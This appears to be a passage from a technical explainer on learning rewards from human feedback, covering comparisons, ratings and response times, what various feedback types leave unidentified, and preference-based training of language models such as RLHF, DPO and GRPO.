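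When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

value of its first state − (rewards in the clip + value of its last state),

where the value of a state is the total reward an agent could still earn from there by acting optimally. In one of the researchers' examples, one car speeds towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another avoids a crash and only scrapes the wall. The first clip has the higher partial return because the crash isn't in it. The second has less regret.

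An agent that confuses the two can even get the order of the classes wrong. Suppose *x* is 0.9, so A is the better choice, and the tutor sees one clip in which A gives fair and another in which B happens to give good. A tutor who judges decisions prefers the first clip. If the agent assumes the tutor is judging outcomes, it concludes that fair is better than good.

Judging decisions can provide information that judging outcomes does not. In the example with the safe and risky actions, a tutor who compares regret prefers the risky action exactly when the prize is above 10, even in a clip where it lost. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind always identify the best policies. However, the tutor must already know which decisions are best, which means resolving the trade-off before the agent can learn it.

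Comparisons based on partial return can also fail to identify the best policies when episodes differ in length. Adding a constant to every reward can then change which policy is best, as shown earlier, but it doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length.

To test both models, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game with rewards presented as amounts of money, then analysed 1,812 comparisons by 50 participants. The regret model predicted the answers better than the partial return model, but neither predicted them well. The average prediction error (cross-entropy loss) was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for random guessing. These losses correspond to giving people's actual answers a typical probability of 57%, 54% and 50%.

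The researchers also trained agents on subsets of these answers. The regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than the other model when the subsets were small, and both models always did when the subsets were large. The participants had practised the game and knew its rewards, so the results may not apply to people who can't recognise a good decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the question is presented.

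### Ratings and cut-points

A tutor can also rate outcomes one at a time. *Ordered-response models* treat each rating as a rough measurement of a hidden quantity *h*, such as how satisfied a person feels. A person answers "bad" if *h* is below the first of two *cut-points*, "fair" if it is between them and "good" if it is above the second. The *ordered probit* model assumes that *h* has a normal distribution within each group of people.

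The ratings don't determine the zero point or unit of *h*. If *h* has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with cut-points at −1 and 0.5, about 16% of answers are bad, 53% fair and 31% good. A mean of 10, a standard deviation of 2 and cut-points at 8 and 11 give the same percentages. Researchers therefore fix two numbers by convention, for example by placing the cut-points at 0 and 1 or by setting one group's mean and standard deviation.

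With three categories and the same cut-points in both groups, the second group's percentages determine its mean and standard deviation. With only two categories, one percentage can't determine both, so researchers need another assumption, such as equal standard deviations.

Choosing a zero point and a unit is harmless, but assuming a normal distribution is a much stronger step because it fixes the relative distances between points on the scale, much as the noise distribution does in the Bradley-Terry model.

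### Can ratings show which group is happier on average?

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that happiness surveys usually can't identify which of two groups has the higher average. Suppose happiness is normally distributed in two towns. Easton has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while Weston has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.5. If the cut-points are at −0.5 and 0.3, the residents answer as follows:

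| Answer | Easton | Weston |
|---|---|---|
| Not too happy | 30.9% | 8.1% |
| Pretty happy | 30.9% | 49.9% |
| Very happy | 38.2% | 42.1% |

Replacing every *h* with e^*h* keeps everyone in the same order, and moving the cut-points to 0.61 and 1.35 keeps everyone's answer the same. But the order of the two towns' averages reverses, because exponentiation stretches the top of the scale, where Easton has more people. The mean of e^*h* for a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is e^(μ + σ²/2), which is 1.65 for Easton and 1.38 for Weston. The survey answers fit both scales equally well, so they can't show which town is happier on average.

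A weaker transformation than e^*h* can also reverse the order. Under e^(*ch*), the order reverses whenever *c* exceeds twice the difference in means divided by the difference in variances, which is 0.4/0.75, or about 0.53. If the group with the higher mean also has the larger spread, compressing the top of the scale reverses the order instead. So under the ordered probit model, some change of scale always reverses the ranking unless the variances are exactly equal.

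Without an assumption about the distribution, the conditions for ranking the groups are very strict. With two possible answers, everyone in one group would have to answer "happy" and everyone in the other "unhappy". Bond and Lang examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and found that the data didn't meet the conditions.

In the table, Weston has fewer people at the bottom and more at the top, so it dominates Easton and comes out ahead under any increasing values for the three answers. The order reverses on the exponentiated scale because Easton's very happy people are much happier on average than Weston's. This is consistent with the dominance theorem, which assumes that each class has one value. An agent has the same problem if "good" covers a range of outcomes and one action's good outcomes tend to be better than another's.

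### How uneven are people's scales?

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, reply that a possible reversal isn't necessarily plausible. If each answer has one fixed average value, changing those values can reverse a comparison only when neither group dominates the other. Reversals that come from within a class depend on unrecorded differences in the extremes of the distribution, and Kaiser and Vendrik call them highly speculative. This is a good reason not to assume such differences exist, but the ratings contain no evidence against them.

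Kaiser and Vendrik also calculate how uneven a scale must be to reverse a result. In US surveys from 1973 to 2006, the shares of people who said they were "very happy" and "not too happy" both fell as income per person rose. With equal spacing, average happiness falls slightly, though the change isn't statistically significant. It rises if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times the next step (*x* above 0.68). They accept that such a ratio may be plausible, but even the most extreme spacing doesn't produce a statistically significant rise.

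Scales with more points require more extreme assumptions. On an 11-point scale, exponentiating the ratings makes the last step more than 8,000 times as large as the first. Most of the reversals that Kaiser and Vendrik found in German data required a stronger transformation than that.

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) collected more direct evidence for *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* by asking people in the US and UK to move sliders along a line to show how far apart the points on an 11-point life-satisfaction scale felt. They measured unevenness by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps by its largest possible value, so 0 means equal gaps and 1 means one gap covers the whole scale. In a 2026 version of the paper, the average unevenness was 0.174.

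For three classes, this measure equals |2*x* − 1|. A score of 0.174 would put *x* at about 0.41 or 0.59, while the reversal in the US income example requires a score of about 0.36. But scores from an 11-point scale may not apply to three classes, and Kaiser and Vendrik think people use three-option scales less evenly. The sliders also measure how far apart the answers feel, while the choice between A and B depends on which gambles someone would accept, and the two need not match.

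Kaiser and Lepinteur then reanalysed about 28,000 estimates from 73 papers on wellbeing. Plausible changes of spacing reversed the sign of about 25% of them, and allowing any increasing scale raised that to about 60%. Estimates of the relative effects of unemployment and income were more fragile, and could vary substantially even when their signs did not. An agent that has to trade one kind of improvement against another needs ratios of this kind. (Comparisons of medians avoid the problem, like the quantile rules described earlier.)

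### What response times add

People usually answer faster when they feel strongly. *Happy Times* (Liu and Netzer, 2023) uses this *chronometric effect* to learn about differences among people who give the same answer. In a survey with two options, someone whose happiness is just above the cut-point should hesitate before answering "happy", while someone far above it should answer quickly.

An online survey of about 8,000 people tested the effect. After each main question, a follow-up asked participants to refine their answer, for example from "rather happy" to "very happy" or "moderately happy". People who gave the more extreme follow-up answer had responded faster to the main question. This held in all 28 comparisons, and 25 were statistically significant at the 1% level.

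In the example of the two towns, suppose the survey offers only "happy" and "unhappy", with the cut-point at 0. Happiness in Easton is symmetrical around 0, so at every speed there are as many happy answers as unhappy ones. In Weston, happy answers outnumber unhappy ones at every speed. If response time depends only on distance from the cut-point, Easton's average is therefore at the cut-point and Weston's is above it, whatever the spacing of the scale. Exponentiation no longer fits the data, because it would put Easton's happy people further from the cut-point than its unhappy people, so the happy people would have to answer faster.

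Response times don't always settle the comparison. If the cut-point were at −1, Easton would have more of the fastest happy answers, and stretching the top of the scale could again reverse the averages. In their own survey, Liu and Netzer could confidently rank group averages in every comparison for attitudes to risk and satisfaction with work and social life. They often couldn't for patience, and the results for overall happiness were mixed.

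With three options, Liu and Netzer couldn't rank the groups on any question. A person in the middle category has a cut-point on either side, so moving away from one means moving towards the other, and the response time no longer shows where the person is. They suggest that surveys recording response times may work better with two options than with more. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) extends the theory to other hidden quantities, such as willingness to pay.

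### Learning rewards from response times

Liu and Netzer's approach is related to a 2021 proposal by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues to use response times to infer utilities from noisy choices. Reward-learning methods often use a more specific model from psychology, the *drift-diffusion model*. In the version used in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), the tutor's leaning starts at 0 and varies randomly over time, with an average drift equal to the difference in reward between the options. The tutor picks one option when the leaning reaches ½ and the other when it reaches −½.

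With these boundaries, the choice rates are exactly those of the Bradley-Terry model. The times add a second way to measure the difference. Let P be the probability of reaching ½ first. The average final leaning is then ½P − ½(1 − P) = P − ½. It must also equal the drift multiplied by the average decision time, so

difference in reward = (P − ½) / average time.

For the tutor at the start of this section, the model predicts these times, in its own units:

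| Comparison | Choice rate P | Average time | (P − ½) / time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair over bad | 0.731 | 0.231 | 1 |
| Good over fair | 0.953 | 0.151 | 3 |

The gaps are again 1 and 3, so *x* is 0.25. If the tutor were more cautious and waited for the leaning to reach a higher level, the formula would scale both gaps by the same factor, leaving *x* unchanged.

Response times help most when preferences are strong. Gaps of 6 and 7 produce choice rates of 99.8% and 99.9%, which are hard to tell apart, but the average response time is about 14% shorter for the larger gap. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, combine response times with choices to learn preferences faster than from choices alone. They assume utility is a weighted sum of known features and let the agent choose its questions.

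*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) develops a training method in which small errors in the estimated response times don't bias the learned rewards. *In-Context Reward Adaptation* considers a model that must adapt to a new kind of person from a few examples, without retraining. It proves that choices alone aren't enough for this in general, but that adding response times makes it possible if several people with the same reward function answer each question. *ResponseRank* (2025) aims to learn the strength of preferences, so that reward models need less data.

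Response times include time spent reading the options and clicking, and mistaking this for decision time distorts the estimate. In the example above, adding 0.1 to both times changes *x* from 0.25 to 0.28, and a very long reading time would move it towards 0.34. Liu and Netzer adjust for differences in people's general speed by comparing each response time with the same person's time on a question about marital status, which needs little thought.

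## Which uses of a learned reward tolerate the missing information

Feedback that doesn't determine *x*, the value of fair, can still be enough for some uses. To choose between A (fair for certain) and B (good with probability 0.7, otherwise bad), the agent only needs feedback that shows whether *x* is above or below 0.7.

### When feedback is enough for a use

Skalse and colleagues turn this idea into a general test. They group together all reward functions that would produce the same data. They also treat each use as a function *g* that maps a reward function to a result, such as the best policy, and group together all reward functions that give the same result. The feedback is enough for the use if every data group lies inside a single result group. With *f* for the function that maps rewards to data, the condition is

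if *f*(*R*) = *f*(*R*′), then *g*(*R*) = *g*(*R*′).

Suppose a tutor will say only whether *x* is above 0.5. The data groups then divide at 0.5, while the result groups for choosing between A and B divide at 0.7. The values from 0.5 to 1 fall on both sides of 0.7, so this question fails the test. An agent told that *x* is below 0.5 can still choose B, but the test requires the feedback to be enough whatever the true reward is. Asking whether *x* is above 0.7 would pass the test.

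Each question reveals something the other doesn't, and asking both divides the range into three groups. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources always leaves less ambiguity than either alone. But further calculation on the same data can't reduce the ambiguity. An agent that scores the classes 1, 2 and 3 by their order still can't tell *x* = 0.5 from *x* = 0.9.

### Changes that leave the data the same

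To describe the data groups, Skalse and colleagues list the changes to a reward function that a type of feedback can't detect. They let the reward depend on the state, the action and the next state. Four kinds of change matter most here:

- *Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- *Potential shaping* assigns a number Φ(*s*) to each state and adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′.
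- *Redistribution* changes the rewards for the different next states an action can lead to, but keeps their average the same.
- *Masking* changes the rewards for transitions that are impossible, or that the agent can't reach from its starting states.

Potential shaping doesn't affect which policy is best, because most of the added terms cancel. The first step adds γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀). The second adds γ²Φ(*s*₂) − γΦ(*s*₁) after discounting, so the γΦ(*s*₁) terms cancel. Over an endless run, only −Φ(*s*₀) is left, which depends only on the starting state. If Φ is the same in every state, shaping adds the same constant to every reward. If a run can end, Φ must be 0 in the final state, so adding a constant no longer counts as shaping. This matches the earlier finding that a constant can change the best policy when episodes differ in length.

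### How much each type of feedback reveals

Noisy comparisons of short stretches of behaviour reveal the most. Under the Bradley-Terry model with a known noise level β, the log-odds of choosing a one-step stretch over an empty one, which is worth 0, are β times the reward for that step. Unlimited answers therefore determine the reward for every possible transition. If β is unknown, the agent can't detect scaling of the reward. A tutor who compares only complete runs reveals less, because shaping adds the same amount to every run when Φ is the same in every starting state. Comparisons of gambles on complete runs can't detect scaling or this kind of shaping.

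What demonstrations reveal about the reward depends on how the expert chooses actions. Skalse and colleagues consider two common models of a noisy expert. A *Boltzmann-rational* expert takes each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's value. A *maximum causal entropy* expert maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. Shaping and redistribution don't change how either expert behaves, so demonstrations can't reveal them. A perfect expert reveals only which actions are best, and only if it takes every action tied for best at least some of the time. Otherwise, an action it never takes could be equally good, and a reward of 0 everywhere would fit any behaviour.

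How much noiseless comparisons of stretches reveal about the size of rewards depends on the environment. If the agent earns one positive reward and then zeros forever, any positive number fits the comparisons, so they reveal nothing about the reward's size. Another environment has one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 1.5 and a discount rate of 0.5. Taking the first action twice earns 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, the same as taking the second once. The tutor's indifference between these fixes the ratio of the rewards and leaves only their scale unknown, as with the sequence questions described earlier.

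| Feedback, in unlimited amounts | Changes it can't detect | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of stretches | Masking of impossible transitions | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with equal Φ in all starting states; masking of unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Comparisons of gambles on complete runs | The same, plus positive scaling | Yes |
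| Demonstrations by a noisy expert | Shaping, redistribution and masking of unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | Any change that keeps the same actions best in the states the expert visits | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of stretches | Scaling and masking of impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of the rewards and which of them are zero | Not always |
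| Noiseless comparisons of complete runs | At least everything that gamble comparisons can't detect | Not always |

Some pairs of rows can't be clearly ranked by how much they reveal about the reward. Gamble comparisons can detect redistribution but not the scale of the rewards, and the reverse is true of a noisy expert with a known noise level. Both reveal less than noisy comparisons of complete runs and more than a perfect expert. For noiseless comparisons of complete runs, Skalse and colleagues prove that certain changes are always undetectable, but in some environments others are too.

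A perfect expert's demonstrations are enough to find the best policy, but they usually don't show how the other policies rank. For example, if an expert always picks A over B and D, the demonstrations don't show whether B is better than D.

### When B succeeds less often

Suppose the agent learns that *x* is below 0.7, so it chooses B. Then conditions change, and B gives good with probability only 0.4. B is now worth 0.4, and the choice depends on whether *x* is above or below 0.4. If *x* is 0.3, B is still better, but if *x* is 0.5, A is. Both values fit what the agent has learned, so it can't tell from the earlier feedback which option is now better.

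If the agent had learned that *x* was above 0.7, A would have been the right choice before and after the change. In general, learning that *x* is below 0.7 determines the choice for any success probability of 0.7 or more, and learning that *x* is above 0.7 determines it for any probability of 0.7 or less.

Data from both environments would narrow the range. If a perfect expert switches from B to A when the probability falls from 0.7 to 0.4, *x* is between 0.4 and 0.7. A noisy expert's choices can reveal *x* itself. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational expert picks B 60% of the time at 0.7 and 45% of the time at 0.4. The log-odds of picking B are then about 0.4 and −0.2. They fall by 0.6 when B's worth falls by 0.3, so each unit of worth adds 2 to the log-odds. At 0.7, B is therefore better than A by 0.4/2 = 0.2, and *x* is 0.5.

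### Why a learned reward can fail after a change

An agent that doesn't know the order of the classes can get more wrong. Suppose it learns a separate reward for each result of B from a noisy expert's demonstrations. The expert's choices depend only on B's average reward, which is 0.7. Rewards of 0.4 for a good result and 1.4 for a bad one give the same average, so they fit the demonstrations equally well. When the success probability falls to 0.4, the learned average rises to 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 1.4 = 1, although B's true average has fallen to 0.4.

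Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen with any numbers. If an action's transition probabilities change, then for any new average we choose, some reward function gives that average and still fits the old ones. In the example, the rewards for good and bad must satisfy two equations, one for the old average and one for the new. These equations always have a solution because the two sets of probabilities differ.

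In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent infers rewards from demonstrations. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that when the transition probabilities change, demonstrations from any of the three kinds of expert aren't enough to guarantee finding even the best policy. The paper measures how far apart two reward functions are by removing differences due to shaping or redistribution, rescaling both functions to the same length and halving the distance between them. The result is 0 if both functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if their rankings are exactly opposite. For any true reward function and any change in the transition probabilities, however small, there are two reward functions that both fit the demonstrations but are 1 apart, or arbitrarily close to 1.

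Rewards of −299.3 for good and 700.7 for bad average 0.7 when B succeeds 70% of the time, just as rewards of 1 and 0 do. If B's success rate falls to 69%, the average under the first pair jumps to 10.7. Knowing the order of the classes rules out such rewards. With bad at 0, good at 1 and *x* between them, the same fall leaves the better choice uncertain only if *x* is between 0.69 and 0.7, and a wrong choice loses at most 0.01.

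The loss can also be small when the distance is 1. Skalse and Abate relate their distance to regret measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, and that gap can be tiny. When B succeeds 40% of the time, *x* = 0.39 and *x* = 0.41 give opposite rankings of A and B, but using the wrong one loses only 0.01.

The problem remains even if we assume that rewards depend only on the state and action. This assumption rules out redistribution alone, but Skalse and Abate point out that redistribution combined with shaping can still satisfy it. For example, a learned reward could include a bonus for choosing B and a penalty for reaching the good state, which cancel on average when B succeeds 70% of the time. If B succeeds only 40% of the time, the agent receives the penalty less often, so B looks better than it is.

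Changing the discount rate from γ₁ to γ₂ causes a similar problem. The old shaping term equals harmless shaping at the new rate plus an extra reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(*s*′) for arriving in *s*′. Φ can be as large as we like, so the extra reward can outweigh the true reward. Skalse and Abate prove that the distance can again reach 1, unless the agent's actions never affect which state comes next.

Gamble comparisons transfer better to new environments. With unlimited comparisons of gambles on complete runs, the agent learns how the tutor ranks every probability distribution over those runs, including distributions that no policy could produce in the old environment. The ranking still applies in a new environment with the same discount rate and no new starting states or transitions, because any policy there produces one of these distributions. In the running example, standard gambles reveal the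 value of *x*, so the agent can choose between A and B for any success probability.

### Unlimited data and a correct model of the feedback

These theorems describe what remains unknown after unlimited data. They don't show which type of feedback is best for a fixed number of questions, which Skalse and colleagues leave for later work. Noisy comparisons come first in the table because unlimited answers reveal every choice probability exactly, but a few hundred answers can't.

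The theorems also assume that the agent correctly models how people produce the feedback. Skalse and colleagues stress that noisy comparisons reveal the sizes of gaps only because of the precise form of the assumed noise. As shown earlier, assuming normal instead of logistic noise can change the choice between A and B.

Skalse and Abate work out which errors in the model of an expert are harmless if the environment stays the same. An agent that assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert still finds the best policies if the real expert takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. It learns the full ranking of policies only if the expert follows the Boltzmann formula exactly, although it can be wrong about the noise level. The maximum causal entropy model also gives the right ranking only if its sole error is the noise level. The model of a perfect expert tolerates no errors.

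None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount rate or wrong transition probabilities. In Weng's two-state example, an expert with a discount rate of 0.9 chooses the steady small rewards if *x* is 0.75. An agent that assumes the expert's rate is 0.5 infers that *x* is at least 0.8. If the agent then uses a rate of 0.5 for its own choices, it also chooses the small rewards, although the big ones would be better.

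### Choosing for the worst case

Skalse and colleagues' test gives only a pass or a fail. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) instead measure how much the agent could lose. They define a loss for each possible output under each reward function, then choose the output with the smallest worst-case loss across all the reward functions that fit the feedback. When the output is a policy, this is minimax regret in whichever environment the agent will face.

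In the changed version of the running example, *x* is below 0.7 and B succeeds 40% of the time. Choosing A could lose up to 0.4, and choosing B up to 0.3. Choosing A with probability 3/7 and B otherwise limits the expected loss to about 0.17. Without the feedback, the best achievable limit would be 0.24, so the feedback helps even though it fails the pass-or-fail test for this choice.

According to Lazzati and Metelli, most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function that fits the feedback and treat it as true. An agent using such a method might pick *x* = 0.5 and choose A, with no indication that it could lose 0.4.

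Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the difference between the two frameworks with two reward functions. One gives three actions rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and the other gives them 1 − Δ, 1 and 0. The best action differs, so feedback that can't distinguish the two functions fails Skalse and colleagues' test, yet always taking the first action loses at most Δ. Lazzati and Metelli recommend an equal mixture of the first two actions, but that is a mistake when Δ is small. If Δ is 0.1, the equal mixture could lose 0.5 on average, compared with at most 0.1 for the first action alone. The best mixture takes the second action one time in eleven and loses at most about 0.09 on average.

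Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much better one policy is than another. It finds the largest and smallest differences that fit the feedback and reports the midpoint, so the estimate can be wrong by at most half the range. In the changed example, B minus A is between −0.3 and 0.4, so the estimate is 0.05, with an error of up to 0.35.

Lazzati and Metelli tested the algorithm on a simulated road with three lanes, where Alice values passing a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The algorithm had to estimate how much more she valued always steering right than always steering left. The true difference was 0.39. It received one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of single runs. The differences that fitted this feedback ranged from −0.62 to 1.02, so the feedback didn't show which policy Alice preferred. The algorithm reported the midpoint, 0.2,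 which could be wrong by at most 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary reward function that fitted the feedback could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

The experiment gave the algorithm the exact policies and transition probabilities. Lazzati and Metelli prove that when the algorithm must estimate them, it can come close to the smallest possible worst-case error with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof requires at least one reward function to satisfy all the feedback by some margin. The proof also assumes all the feedback is true, so a wrong answer from Alice could make the algorithm's stated error limit too low.

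## Comparisons and pass-or-fail rewards in language model training

Developers first train a language model on large amounts of text, then adjust it using judgements of its responses. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a *reward model* to these choices, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model. In both methods, people compare responses to one prompt at a time and never say how much an improvement on one prompt matters compared with an improvement on another.

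### Two prompts and two models

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that an algorithm cannot always select the best available model if it sees only which response is better on each prompt, and not by how much.

The proof needs only two models that differ on two prompts. Suppose model 1 gives the better answer to a question about a drug dose, and model 2 writes the better birthday poem. Two developers agree on which response to each prompt is better, but one cares more about the dose and prefers model 1, while the other cares more about the poem and prefers model 2. Their comparisons are identical, so however many the algorithm collects, it must select the same model for both developers, and one of them gets the wrong model.

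Whitfill and Slocum assume that the developer's preferences over whole models meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. A model's worth is then the sum of its expected rewards across all prompts. Adding a different constant to each prompt's rewards doesn't change the developer's preferences, but any rescaling must multiply the rewards for every prompt by the same number. Rewards for different prompts therefore share a unit, which can't be determined by comparing responses to the same prompt.

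The theorem describes a worst case. Comparisons are enough to select the best available model if it is at least as good as the others on every prompt, or if training can improve every response independently. In practice, the same parameters affect many responses, and developers keep the model close to its starting point, so improving one response can make another worse. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run and found that 27% ended with a higher loss than at the start, although the average loss fell. This suggests that real training involves trade-offs, but not that a different weighting would have led to a better model.

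### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking labellers for their *willingness to pay*, the most they would spend to get the better response instead of the worse one. They fit the reward model so that the difference between the two responses' scores matches the stated amount. An improvement worth $5 then counts as much as five improvements worth $1. They prove that this method selects the best model if there are enough of these labels to cover every prompt and pair of responses.

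The proof assumes that the amounts are accurate and that a dollar is worth the same to the labeller on every prompt. The amounts must also reflect the developer's priorities, since the theorem is about the developer's preferences. To combine labellers, Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by their standard deviation. This variance normalisation, described earlier, removes any real difference in how much the labellers care.

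Five labellers provided over 25,000 judgements. They reported that stating an amount took about 6% to 10% longer than a plain comparison. One labeller preferred a list of common data structures to a response containing only an error message by 6.34. Another pair, two acceptable explanations of "nuclear family", received a value of 0.13.

The labellers stated these amounts but didn't pay them. Whitfill and Slocum cite research finding that stated and real payments usually don't differ greatly, but that research didn't concern chatbot responses. Exaggerating every amount by the same factor would be harmless, but exaggerating mainly on medical prompts would give those prompts too much weight. Agreement among the labellers was also only about 67% on a small shared set.

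### Do the amounts lead to better models?

In one experiment, Whitfill and Slocum used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that a labeller could judge each model as a whole. They compared DPO with *cardinal DPO* (CDPO), which fits the stated amounts. CDPO favoured the labeller's preferred model in 90.27% of 401 cases, compared with 83.29% for DPO. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, where CDPO was right 91.67% of the time and DPO 33.33%. A tie counts as a success for both methods, so these percentages imply 12 ties, 32 cases where only CDPO was right and 4 where only DPO was.

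The amounts people gave for single prompts mostly agreed with their judgements of whole models. The researchers tried several designs in a pilot and expanded this one after it looked promising, so the advantage may be overstated.

Another experiment used an existing reward model as a simulated labeller. CDPO reached a 50% higher average reward than DPO and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. But CDPO received the exact reward differences, which human labellers can't provide.

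The final experiment trained a model with 7 billion parameters on the human labels:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as rated by another language model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
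| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did worse on style and better on substance, as one would expect if the amounts shifted training towards more important improvements. However, the gains are small, both models lost almost all their Arena-Hard contests, and Whitfill and Slocum report no significance tests for this experiment. The results also depend on how closely training keeps the model to its starting point. CDPO led 65% to 50% on the table's first measure when the researchers loosened this constraint, but both methods scored 34% when they tightened it.

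### Strategies that do well but seldom win

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) studies how large the loss can be. It treats a language model as a collection of *circuits*, or ways of answering, learned in initial training. Further training determines which circuit handles which prompts. Because the model can't tell all prompts apart, it must use the same circuit for many of them.

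Zhao and colleagues prove that even unlimited, error-free comparisons can leave the model far from the best one. For any training method, there are utilities for which the best achievable model is better than the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of circuits, even if the utilities for each prompt add up to 1.

An example adapted from theirs has three prompts that the model can't tell apart, so it must choose one strategy for all of them:

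| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Unusual | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The careful strategy has the highest total but is not the best on any prompt. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that a Bradley-Terry reward model with unlimited data and a separate score for each response ranks responses by their Borda scores, the share of comparisons they win. Across the three prompts, the direct strategy wins four of its six comparisons, the careful one three and the unusual one two, so RLHF selects the direct strategy. If the careful strategy's 0.5 were 0.1, every comparison would stay the same, but the direct strategy would have the highest total.

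Zhao and colleagues think this problem affects *backtracking*, in which a model stops to check and correct its reasoning. Backtracking wastes time on easy questions but can fix a wrong answer on hard ones. For 50 maths and reasoning questions, they paired two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. A language model standing in for a human annotator usually preferred the answer without backtracking. The test doesn't show whether people would choose the same way. Because both answers in each pair were correct, it also left out the cases where backtracking helps most.

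A few numerical judgements could prevent most of the loss. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps the loss within a constant factor, and the number of numerical questions it requires grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of circuits.

### Can choice frequencies supply the weights?

A defender of Bradley-Terry could object that these theorems ignore how often people choose one option over another, which indicates how far apart the two options are. If the noise is the same size on every prompt, the log-odds of those choices also provide the common unit for measuring improvements that is missing according to Whitfill and Slocum's theorem.

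Whitfill and Slocum reply that choice rates can be a poor guide to importance. Almost everyone would prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice. Both choice rates are close to 100%, so Bradley-Terry treats the two improvements as about equally important. Whitfill and Slocum add that real datasets usually contain only one comparison per pair, which isn't enough to estimate a choice rate. But a reward model can learn from similar pairs, so this objection is weaker than the first.

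They also point out that the stated amounts don't follow a logistic distribution. This is weak evidence against Bradley-Terry, because that model assumes logistic errors in judging each pair but assumes nothing about how the true differences vary between pairs. More usefully, CDPO predicted the amounts for new pairs with 56% less squared error than DPO, so the amounts contain information that DPO doesn't recover from choices. This doesn't prove that the amounts measure importance correctly.

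Zhao and colleagues doubt that noise reliably indicates preference strength, and they show that even a correct noise model may not be enough to determine how much one prompt matters compared with another. In one form of Bradley-Terry, the chance of choosing a response is its utility divided by the sum of both utilities. Utilities of 1 and 0.5 give the same choice rate, 2/3, as utilities of 0.2 and 0.1, so choices reveal only the ratio of utilities within each prompt.

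### When the only classes are pass and fail

For maths and programming, an automatic checker can often replace human judges by marking each response as pass or fail. With only these two classes, knowing that a pass is better than a fail is enough to rank models on a single prompt, but not to determine how much a pass on one prompt is worth compared with a pass on another.

Suppose model 1 passes 60% of the time on a routine prompt and 5% on a hard one, while model 2 passes 50% and 12%. Model 1 has the higher average pass rate, 32.5% compared with 31%. But model 2 is better if a success on the hard prompt is worth more than about 1.43 times as much as one on the routine prompt. The checker's marks don't include the relative value of the two successes, so averaging the pass rates treats them as equally valuable.

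Pass-or-fail rewards can also hide differences between responses to the same prompt. *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) analyses a two-step task in which the checker gives no reward unless both steps are right, so a response that gets only the first step right scores the same as one that gets both wrong. The paper's method gives proportional credit for partial progress, which restores the class between complete failure and success but also assigns it a numerical value.

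### Normalising within a prompt

*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a common training method, has the model answer each prompt several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly training makes each response more or less likely.

Suppose one of eight responses passes. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the passing response has an advantage of 0.875/0.33 = 2.65 and the others have −0.38. If four pass, each passing response has an advantage of 1 and each failing response has −1.

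Subtracting the average doesn't change the objective, but dividing by the standard deviation does. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the effect for pass-or-fail rewards. Each update moves the model towards the correct responses and away from the incorrect ones. The multiplier on this update is the standard deviation σ with the division and σ² without it, as in a variant called Dr. GRPO.

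| Passes out of eight | Multiplier without division | Multiplier with division |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

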